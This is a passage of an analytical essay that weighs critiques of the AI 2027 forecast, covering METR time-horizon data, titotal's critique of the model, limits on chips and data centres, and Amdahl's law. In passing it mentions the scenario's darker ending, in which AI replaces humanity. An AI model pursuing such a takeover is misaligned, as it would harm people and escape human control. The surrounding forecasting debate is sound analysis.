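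The tasks themselves were another worry. Transformer counted 170 in METR's original suite, of which 66 take people 30 seconds or less and 7 take at least eight hours. The other 97 supply nearly all the evidence on tasks between those lengths. They come from a larger collection called HCAST, and METR acknowledges that about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which the models have probably seen in training. Transformer could not establish how many of the 97 have public solutions. *How to game the METR plot* goes further, saying that 14 prompts "ruled AI discourse in 2025", but it welcomes the attempt to measure task length, which is closer than a test score to what matters for automation.

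The AI Futures Project accepts that benchmarks are only a proxy for real ability and that their trends sometimes break. In December 2025, it still considered METR's suite the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. That is a reasonable defence of using the suite, but the best available benchmark can still be inaccurate.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful applications, and both from adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. An AI can sometimes manage a task long before it is reliable enough for a product, and adoption can take longer still. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a high score on the bar exam is little evidence that an AI can practise law, because lawyers don't spend their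 days answering exam questions. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

The *AI 2027* forecasters answer the reliability objection separately from the adoption one, by pointing to their list of gaps between a benchmark and a working superhuman coder. When the host of AI Explained raised the reliability problem, Lifland replied that the forecast did estimate the gaps, and that it was fair to think they would take longer to cross. The host answered that the list left out private knowledge. He expected AI to beat humans on every public benchmark by 2027 or 2028, but to keep odd weaknesses wherever specialist companies owned the necessary data or it existed only in top researchers' heads.

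Anton Leicht made a similar argument about adoption, that investors would stop paying without successful products. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most of the development in their story happens inside AI companies, out of public view. An AI company can use its own coding model without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Kokotajlo's team thought private demonstrations would keep investors paying for the year or so they expected takeoff to last. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger objection to forecasts of economic change than to a date for the Automated Coder, unless it cuts off funding first.

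### titotal and the accelerating curve

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timelines forecast after going through its code. Much of it concerned the accelerating curve, to which Lifland had given a 45% chance. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter, n doublings take

T(n) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

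The total never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value and even if AI doesn't speed up research.

Peter Johnson tested the forecasters' simulation by starting it from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, because about half the simulations assumed that the horizon doubles at a steady or slowing pace, which takes far longer from such a low start.

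Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in December 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is. If doubling takes 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, the doubling before it took 5 months and the one before that 5.6. If the true horizon turns out to be a quarter of 15 minutes, those two extra doublings should therefore add about 10.6 months to the expected wait. Under the published rule, which leaves the first doubling at 4.5 months, they add only 1.5 months.

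The table shows how long each version takes to reach Lifland's ten-year bar, before any speed-up from AI research.

| Starting horizon | Steady doublings | Accelerating, first doubling always 4.5 months | Accelerating, doubling time tied to ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months | 37 months |
| 3.75 minutes | 82 months | 38 months | 47 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months | about 160 years |

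The correction makes sense, and the forecasters never meant the curve to apply to nanoseconds. However, it makes errors about present ability matter again. titotal had complained that every simulation started from exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurement was uncertain. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that adding uncertainty would have little effect. But under their correction, a fourfold error in the starting value would change the forecast date by most of a year.

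### How much evidence the curve had

A formula can behave oddly at the extremes and still describe the next few years well. titotal's more damaging point was that the data gave little reason to choose this formula. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 data points then on METR's graph. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon while the other reached only a few months.

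*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reached a similar conclusion using four trajectories, including steady growth, accelerating growth and an S-curve that levels off. A forecaster's choice among them depends mostly on their prior beliefs. Even *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal that defends imperfect forecasting models, agreed that the curve was strange. Its author had already set the probability of accelerating growth to roughly zero when trying the simulation.

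Lifland and Kokotajlo liked titotal's demonstration that many curves fit the same data, and agreed that a recent speed-up in METR's trend was weak evidence. They also accepted that one of their published arguments was flawed. They had argued that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, and that allowing for this would make the trend look more accelerated. As titotal had pointed out, shrinking delays make progress look faster than it is.

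Their case for acceleration now rests on two conceptual arguments. One is that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with finite effective compute, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point. METR made the same argument when it introduced the measure. titotal replied that a task that takes a human infinite time makes no sense. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that "infinite" only means that the AI succeeds often enough at tasks of every length that humans can complete.

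Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, who worked at METR at the time, pointed out that METR times only the people who succeed. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and does it in an hour. An AI that succeeds on 30% of such tasks is far better at them than people in general, yet its 50% horizon on them is less than an hour. An AI can therefore be better than humans without having an infinite horizon on METR's definition. Lifland prefers a definition that assumes the person would finish eventually.

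The other reason Lifland expects later doublings to come more easily is the skills they require. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better planning and error correction, which help with every part of a long project. titotal doubted that this applies to language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

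Even if both arguments are right, neither establishes when the acceleration starts. Time horizons could eventually become infinite but grow only exponentially for years before that. Lifland's intuition is that the acceleration becomes substantial when horizons are somewhere between a few weeks and a few months.

### What Lifland changed

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, the most important of which was a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research. titotal found it by running the model backwards. The code implied that AI had made research slower than it would have been without AI, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve matched past time horizons much better, but the steady curve matched the earliest points worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed much of the improvement to luck, since they hadn't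 checked the fit before publishing.

titotal also found that the second forecasting method, benchmarks and gaps, didn't use its fitted RE-Bench curve directly. Each forecaster had entered a personal estimate of when AI would match the best humans on the benchmark. Lifland and Kokotajlo said that their write-up had included those estimates and some of the reasons for them, but agreed that it was unclear and rewrote it.

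The *AI 2027* website also showed a graph with an accelerating curve running through past AI models to March 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo later cited new AI models that landed near the curve as support for the forecast. titotal discovered that the timelines model hadn't produced the curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that they should have used a real simulation or labelled the curve more clearly, and later found a bug in it. They disputed that the curve had exaggerated their success. The timelines model's central path was lower than the curve in 2025, so the new results would have looked even better against that path.

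The corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson, and a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo called this a substantial change but a normal one for a young field, and pointed out that 30% is still a lot. The median moved by more than two years after outsiders read the code, so the model was not strong evidence for a particular year, but the critics hadn't shown that 2027 was implausible.

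Lifland moved further from titotal on the curve. He now gives accelerating growth about a 90% chance, twice as much as before. The AI Futures Model treats the amount of acceleration as uncertain, whereas the original model fixed it at 10%. The new model still predicts later dates because of its other changes.

The result still depends heavily on that number. In the new model, d is the effective compute needed for each doubling of the time horizon relative to the one before, counted in factors of ten. Suppose that an Automated Coder is 16.3 doublings away, as in the 15-minute example, and that the next doubling takes one unit of progress. The total is then

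1 + d + d² + …, continued for 16.3 doublings.

That comes to 16.3 units with d = 1 (plain exponential growth), 15.1 with d = 0.99, 9.3 with Lifland's median of 0.92, and 3.3 with d = 0.7.

Lifland tried to estimate d by judging how hard various jumps would be before calculating what his answers implied. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks gave 0.93, and comparing the jump from one week to four weeks with the jump from one year to four years gave 0.7. He described this as weak evidence, but better than most of what was available.

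Forecast dates also shift with new measurements. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's enlarged set of tasks and results from newer models.

Filan asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit past data equally well and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland said that relying on intuition is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more people agree on how to extend. titotal's central objection therefore still applies to the later model, although the assumption is now explicit and readers can change it.

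### Fiction, hype and bets

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario* (May 2025), Marcus called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He thought its thriller style made up for missing explanations. Each AI in the story is much better than the last, but the story includes little about how anyone builds it. Agent-2, for example, improves by training on data that other AIs generate. Marcus noted that this works in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to generate reliable data about what would happen in a war between India and Pakistan.

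Lifland gave AXRP a more ordinary explanation of why Kokotajlo had expected such rapid progress. When they began writing in 2024, Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, that companies had done little training on those, and that scaling up by a few more factors of ten might be enough. This suggests how progress could be rapid, but it doesn't answer Marcus's question about where the training data would come from in fields without checkable answers.

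Marcus also tried to show how improbable the story was. He assumed it required eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, and multiplied those chances to get about 4 in 100 billion. That result depends on the developments being independent. If the same underlying fact made all eight happen or fail together, the chance would be 5%. Lifland and his co-authors think some of the main steps are closely linked, since an early Automated Coder would be evidence that superintelligence also needs less compute and fewer new ideas than expected. Marcus's figure is also for the darker ending, in which AI replaces humanity. He called the timelines appendix thoughtful and accepted that it contained a decent argument that superhuman coding could arrive by 2027, but stressed that this didn't mean it would.

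When Marcus calls the scenario hype, he is objecting to its effects. He agrees that governments should prepare for dangerous AI, but he argues that stories of imminent superintelligence are practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which want investors to believe the same thing. He also argues that the plot's rivalry between the United States and China encourages both countries to race. He may be right about these effects, but they don't show that the forecast is wrong.

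Readers can check *AI 2027* against its dates and numbers. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited bets, and Diego Basch made an even $100 bet that no AI would meet their definition of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against the authors' $100 that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story. The scenario also makes smaller predictions, such as that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. Marcus has made checkable predictions too. In May 2025, he thought there was only a small chance that reliable AI agents would be truly advancing AI research by the end of that year.

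The year in the title of *AI 2027* is harder to defend. Lifland told AXRP that the story's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication the median had moved later, and rewriting the story to match would have taken a lot of work. The discussion in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes a front-page footnote in which the authors said their medians were somewhat later than the story's dates, but readers could easily miss that footnote under a title that names 2027.

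titotal argued that the harm came from people treating rough models as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that people have to make those decisions anyway, and they think a rough model plus judgement is better than judgement alone. Even someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to spend years at law school is making an assumption about it. titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed, but said this advice doesn't settle how likely the early dates are. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next thousand years will plan very differently from someone who gives even a little weight to the dates that researchers at AI companies expect.

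## The case that forecasts ignore limits on chips, energy and computation

*The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, an issue of a Substack newsletter, says the scenario ignores chip factories, data centres and electricity, but Dean's compute forecast covers all three. The newsletter also calls the energy needs insurmountable, because training the models might take more power than several nuclear plants produce. Dean's forecast already includes 60 GW for the end of 2027, roughly the output of 60 large reactors.

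Other critics make three stronger arguments, which people often conflate. The first is that chips are close to their physical limits. The second is that factories and power stations take years to build. The third is a logical objection, that forecasters who extrapolate past progress assume compute will keep growing as it did. These arguments could imply a permanent ceiling on AI, a delay, or only a higher price for each improvement.

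### Chips that wait for data

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let people train and run large models on few chips. Dettmers (2025) argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that people who forecast AGI treat computation as abstract and forget that it is a physical process.

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them. Smaller transistors have greatly reduced the resources needed for the arithmetic, but moving the numbers still takes a lot, and Dettmers says the amount grows with the square of the distance they travel. His example is the cache, a small store of memory close to the processor. Chips have several levels of cache made with the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because they are further away. He says manufacturers could easily make a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second, but no memory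 could supply it with numbers fast enough.

Suppose a chip can do 1,000 operations in the time it takes one number to arrive. Unless the program uses each number 1,000 times, the arithmetic circuits spend part of their time idle. Doubling their speed would only increase their idle time.

Dettmers thinks that the performance of AI chips per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that manufacturers can add only once. They added faster memory and special circuits for the arithmetic that neural networks use most, and switched from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones, which take up less memory and move faster. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, so manufacturers can't shrink them much further. He expects improvements in how companies connect chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also considers the transformer, the design behind most large language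 models, close to physically optimal, so he doesn't expect much help from new designs.

The last step in Dettmers's argument is that every field needs exponentially more resources to keep improving at a steady pace. Suppose each equal improvement in AI takes ten times as much compute as the one before. If chips become ten times cheaper to use in the meantime, the price stays the same. If chips stop improving, a step that costs $1 billion is followed by steps that cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Dettmers believes better chips used to cancel out the rising cost and no longer do. In December 2025, he thought this left one or perhaps two more years of scaling. He doesn't think a superintelligent AI could escape the problem, since it would need the same resources to improve itself.

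Training compute has grown mainly because companies have bought more chips and used more of them for training, though Dettmers is right that cheaper computation has helped. Dean assumed that chips of a given size become about 1.35 times as powerful each year, while the compute behind the largest models grows about fourfold. If chips stopped improving and companies kept adding them at the same pace, training compute would still grow about threefold a year. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes, a doubling time of seven months would lengthen to about nine.

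The physical argument therefore implies that each improvement will cost more and that there will be some delay. Dettmers's argument for a ceiling also requires the money to run out, which depends on investors and customers as well as on physics.

The claim in Dettmers's title also depends on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He doubts that general-purpose robots will be worth their cost. The AI Futures Project's definition covers only cognitive tasks, so an AI that did all scientific research but couldn't do physical tasks such as folding laundry would meet that definition without contradicting Dettmers's claim.

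He also doesn't think that today's AI is useless. In January 2026, he published *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, a guide to automating one's own work, though he reports in it that after spending more than 100 hours building an AI system for his email, he was faster with ordinary Gmail. That month he also described earlier work in which he raised a small open model's score on a test of fixing software bugs from 0% to 24%, close to GPT-4o's 25% at the time. He did it largely by correcting small errors in how the model copied function names and closed its commands. This fits his view that clever work can fill gaps, since a small model was catching up with a larger one, but it also shows that a model can improve without new chips.

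### Unused capacity and older chips

Dan Fu, who leads the team at Together AI that writes low-level programs for AI chips, replied to this argument a week later. According to the summary of his reply in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), even leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing capacity, and running finished models often uses less than 10%. Fu thinks engineers can use much of the remaining capacity by designing software and hardware together and by training with 4-bit numbers.

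Better utilisation could bring a large but limited gain. Raising it from 20% to 40% would double the useful compute, which equals about six months of growth at fourfold a year. Even perfect utilisation, which nobody expects, would add only about 14 months' growth, and the gain would be a one-off like those Dettmers lists. Running models leaves more room for improvement, since going from 5% to 40% would cut the chip time for each answer to about an eighth. How much of this engineers can achieve depends partly on memory, which Dettmers himself raises, because chips that sit idle waiting for data won't speed up until programmers find ways to move less of it.

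*AI 2027* had already assumed some of this improvement. Dean put utilisation at 30% for Agent-1's training run. At 20%, the company would have needed 50% more chips, or about three and a half more months of growth in compute.

Fu also argues that existing models are a lagging indicator, because companies trained them on older chips. In December 2025, clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had yet to affect the models that people could use. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, explains in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that new chips might go to training first because the first batches are too small to serve a large new model to all of a company's users. It makes sense to train the next model on those batches, then serve it once enough chips of the same kind have arrived.

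Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, but if models lag behind chips, a disappointing model in late 2025 would be weak evidence of what the newest hardware could do. By May 2026, Mythos had a time horizon about seven times as long as GPT-5's, so there was no sign of a plateau in the first months of the period Dettmers meant.

### An earlier ceiling

Dettmers had predicted a hardware limit before. In a 2015 blog post, he estimated that running the human brain's algorithms would take at least 10²¹ operations per second, and concluded that a technological singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. In a 2021 comment on LessWrong, he wrote that chips would hit hard physical limits within a couple of years and that models would not improve much after that. He considered another hundredfold increase in capability realistic and anything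 more wishful thinking.

People on LessWrong criticised both the estimate and the conclusion. One critic argued in a 2021 reply that Dettmers had multiplied quantities that he should have added. His formula multiplied the number of a neuron's synapses, where it receives signals, by the number of branches that carry those signals to the cell body. The critic said this would make sense only if every synapse interacted separately with every branch. With 1,000 synapses and 50 branches, for example, the formula gives 50,000 calculations, whereas handling each synapse and then each branch takes 1,050. According to the critic, this error and similar ones in how Dettmers treated time made his figure about 50,000 times too high. The critic did not present the correction as a new estimate of what a brain requires.

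Other readers pointed out that people had often wrongly predicted the end of progress in computing. They also noted that a limit on how good chips can be doesn't limit how cheaply manufacturers can produce them.

Compute has since grown with no apparent ceiling. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reconstructed how much compute OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025, and found that both this compute and OpenAI's time horizons grew at roughly constant exponential rates. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a million of them reach Dettmers's 10²¹ in theory, and the world now has more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Dettmers had expected that much computation to stay out of reach for the rest of the century, but companies reached it in about ten years by buying and connecting very large numbers of chips. Nobody has shown that these chips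 could simulate a brain, however, and Dettmers called his figure an underestimate.

His current argument could still be right, since manufacturers can't shrink transistors or number formats forever. His earlier failure is a reason to distrust his dates more than his physics. He focused mostly on how much better chips could get and underestimated how much people would spend on them.

### Factories take years

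A company can spend more only if suppliers can build what it orders. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how this limit changes as AI companies grow. It defines lead time as the time from planning a new AI model project to deploying the model.

| What the company has to do | Its investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
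| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expand an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Several of these estimates are at the low end of what has happened. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Meta's Hyperion data centre, at more than 1.5 GW, had an expected lead time of four to five years. But xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

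Long construction times don't slow growth by themselves. If a company starts a bigger data centre every year and each takes three years to build, it still opens a bigger one every year. Growth slows if larger projects take longer, or if investors wait to see whether one project pays off before they fund the next. Epoch AI expects both to happen. A thousandfold expansion would cost trillions of dollars and could be a mistake, so investors are likely to proceed in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold each. When OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

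Suppose three tenfold steps have lead times of two, three and four years. The thousandfold expansion takes nine years if investors wait for each step to finish before paying for the next, but only four if they order everything at the start and the projects don't delay one another.

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. In 2025, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was expanding it about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to reach that amount around 2035.

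These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI was more confident about the direction of the effect on lead times than about its size, which it thought could plausibly be half as large. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government determined to win a race could pay for everything at once. Investors may also learn to predict returns without waiting for a finished product. Robots might eventually speed up construction, but only if AI is already very capable.

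The argument implies a delay, which matters more for forecasts about the 2030s than for *AI 2027*. If a large data centre takes two or three years to build, most of the sites that companies use in 2027 must have been in progress by 2025. Epoch AI also thought that companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. The takeoff in *AI 2027* happens over months, and Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast its length assuming no growth in training compute. Slow factory construction can't delay the takeoff unless AI research itself needs more chips to continue. For AGI to arrive in 2035, by contrast, much of the compute would have to come from factories that nobody has started to build.

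### Growth that the forecast assumes

METR's time horizons rose during years when companies used several times more compute each year. If the growth in compute caused that rise, anyone who extends the line on METR's graph is also assuming that companies will keep multiplying their compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives a short derivation of a proportional link between the two trends.

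Let C be training compute, E experiment compute and A algorithmic efficiency, so that the time horizon depends on A × C. If E keeps growing at a constant rate, A eventually settles into a constant growth rate too:

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E,

where λ measures how much additional experiment compute speeds up research and β, as in the AI Futures Model, how quickly ideas get harder to find. Slower compute growth therefore hurts twice, once through smaller training runs and again through slower discovery of better algorithms.

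Suppose, as an extreme case, that λ and β are both 1, and that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow fourfold a year until experiment compute stops growing. Research then adds the same amount to A each year instead of multiplying it. After five years, algorithms are about 8 times as efficient, whereas on the old trend they would have been 1,024 times as efficient. In this case, a chip shortage would remove far more than the half of progress that came directly from compute, because it would also slow algorithmic progress.

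The paper then used OpenAI's own plans for spending on compute. Under these plans, spending grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On the old trend, AI would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2029. With the slower compute growth, it would do so in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them remains when the slowdown begins.

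For the same reason, the delay shrinks if AI is ahead of the trend before the slowdown begins. Mythos reached 16 hours in May 2026, nearly three times what a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 would have given. If the doubling time stays at seven months, AI would reach one-month tasks about two years later, in 2028, around when OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow down. That date is very rough because METR's measurements are unreliable at this length, but a slowdown in 2028 would delay this milestone much less than the 2025 calculation suggests.

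As a check on the model, the paper compared different sizes of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, the models use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though they levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The paper called this evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive. The comparison supports the link between compute and ability when algorithms stay the same, but it doesn't test the more controversial assumption that researchers need ever more compute to find better algorithms.

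### After 2028

*Comments on AI 2027* similarly objected that companies couldn't pay for even the halved growth in compute that the timelines forecast assumed from 2029. A leading company's spending on research and development, about $4 billion in 2024, would reach $183 billion in 2028 if it grew 2.6-fold a year. That is more than the $155 billion that venture capitalists worldwide invested in business software in 2024. Boeing's 787 airliner, which the critic considered the most expensive private research project ever, cost about $45 billion over eight years.

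The critic thought that unless AI companies made a profit, investors would stop funding them and progress would slow sharply. A superhuman coder might arrive in 2027 if the compute available that year were enough, but if it needed one more year of growth in compute, it might not arrive until the mid-2030s or later.

Lifland answered that his growth rates after 2028 were quick guesses and that the objection seemed plausible. He agreed it was a reason for a long tail, and put a 10% chance on dates after 2050. He was very sceptical of the cliff. If AI is close to AGI in 2027, he expects it to bring in more revenue and keep investors interested, even if growth slows somewhat.

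Lifland's answer about the cliff is convincing, because a cliff would require funding to stop suddenly just as AI was becoming much more useful. But the critic was right that the forecast depended on an assumption about funding that the forecasters had hardly examined.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimated how much growth in training compute would slow if AI does not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Growth in spending has been raising the compute for the largest training runs about 3.55-fold a year, or 2,000-fold in six years. Without that growth, only improvements in price and performance would remain, at perhaps 1.4-fold a year, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. In the discussion that followed, the estimate rose to about 1.55-fold a year because AI companies could still increase their spending somewhat, which moved the date to about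 2045. The delay would last decades only if large investments fail to produce much that people will pay for.

Training text may run short at about the same time. Before *AI 2027*, the best-known case for AGI by 2027 was Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that another few factors of ten in compute would take AI from the level of a bright high-school student to that of an expert researcher. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) objected that such forecasts also assume a growing supply of good data. Analysts then expected companies to use up high-quality public text by about 2028, and much expert knowledge has never been written down. Aschenbrenner expected companies to find a way around this, perhaps with AI-generated data, but Kannegieter thought he was taking the solution on faith.

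Kannegieter's other objections were about reasoning and made-up facts, so they fall under the complaint that forecasts overstate current capabilities. He considered none of the obstacles inherently unsolvable, but argued that solving them would take new tools and more time. He pointed out that even with a ten-year delay, AGI would arrive much sooner than most AI researchers expected in surveys at the time.

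### Amdahl's law

Even with plenty of chips and data, one slow part of a process can hold up the rest. Computer engineers express this as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times faster. For example, speeding up 90% of a project 1,000-fold makes the project only about 10 times faster, because the remaining 10% still takes as long as before.

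In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman (2025) applied this to the takeoff forecast. He added up the forecasters' estimates of how long humans would need to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence without AI's help or more compute: about 3.4 years for one stage, 19 for the next and 95 for the last. The scenario fits these roughly 117 years of work into about a year by assuming very large speed-ups. The table shows how much of the work could stay at human speed on that timeline, even if AI did the rest instantly.

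| AI available | Assumed speed-up of AI research | Largest share of work still at human speed | Hours per 2,000-hour working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% | 400 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% | 80 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% | 8 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

Newman doubted that AI could speed up everything so evenly. Besides running experiments, people building a model collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check for safety. He imagined 200 such activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gave no help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work would go no faster, so the total speed-up could never exceed 100-fold.

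That would delay superintelligence but not prevent it. At 100 times human speed, Newman's total of about 117 years would still take only 14 months. If 10% of the work stayed at human speed, it would take about 12 years. So Amdahl's law allows anything from a very fast takeoff to a slow one, depending on how much of the work stays at human speed, which nobody has measured.

The forecasters had partly anticipated the objection. They argued that even if researchers spend half their time carrying out experiments and AI can't speed that up at all, AI could still more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments. Newman agreed that this argument holds when progress is the product of two factors, but he doubted that good choices could make up for every slow activity.

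The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a more damaging reply. He argued that a superhuman AI researcher can, by definition, do the whole job of the best human researchers, including any parts that would otherwise slow the work down. Even if it were only as good as people at Newman's ten awkward activities, it could do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000.

In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted that he had misunderstood the milestones and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each one. But the difficulty then comes earlier, because if a superhuman AI researcher must be good at nearly everything, companies have to build something close to AGI without one to help them. Newman therefore thought he might need to lengthen his estimates for reaching the milestones. Lifland expects a smaller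 gap between easy and hard activities, because months-long coding projects already include many vague steps that are hard to check.

Some of the work also can't be sped up by an AI that thinks faster. An experiment that needs 1,000 chips for a week still needs them for a week, and someone has to replace the chips that fail. Greenblatt agreed that compute could be a very important bottleneck and said the argument should be about compute directly. He guessed that better choices and flawless execution could make the same compute more than 100 times as useful. He based this on his impression that the best employees at AI companies use compute about ten times as well as typical ones, and on the assumption that the pattern continues far beyond the human range. Newman still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe with a nearly fixed supply of chips, data and human experts, though he admitted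 his intuition might be wrong.

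## Were current capabilities overstated? The record since 2025

*AI 2027* gave figures for test scores, revenue and computing power every few months from mid-2025 onward, so its authors could check it before 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that the quantities they could measure were moving at about 65% of the pace in the story. In July they added a note that, with more data, the figure looked more like 75%.

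### The authors grade themselves

For each prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the story. A score of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is taking twice as long. The story begins in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months later. At 65% of that pace it would take 51 months, until mid-2029. At 75% it would take 44 months, until the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they thought the real date would be later than this simple calculation implied.

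The overall score depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, and those were mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean score is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within each category first, which lowered the score to 58–66%. The AI Futures Project explained that most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of compute, so it didn't want the compute predictions to dominate the result.

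| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench prediction was the clearest miss. The best score at the time was 72%, and it rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, called the prediction remarkably close. It credited the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, with 80% in August 2025 and a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 82% at the end of September. Lifland and Kokotajlo used a lower score for Opus 4.1. The difference probably arises because companies often publish one score for a single attempt at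 each problem and a higher one for choosing the best of several attempts.

Their grade for time horizons depends on which curve they use for comparison. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the faster curve on the *AI 2027* website, which titotal had shown to be wrong. Someone who had seen only the website's curve would therefore have good reason to call the forecast too fast.

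Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, also lagged. It matters more than a test score because it drives everything that follows in the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up software research in early 2025. After they lowered that estimate, their figure for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original figure for the start of the story. On this measure, the complaint that forecasters overstate current systems was correct, although nobody can observe uplift directly and both figures are educated guesses.

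The story's description of AI agents in 2025 was more cautious than its critics often suggest. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that agents would be "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable". They expected that personal assistants able to order food or add up expenses would struggle to attract users, and that coding agents would become useful sooner. Lifland and Kokotajlo later judged this broadly accurate, and thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than predicted.

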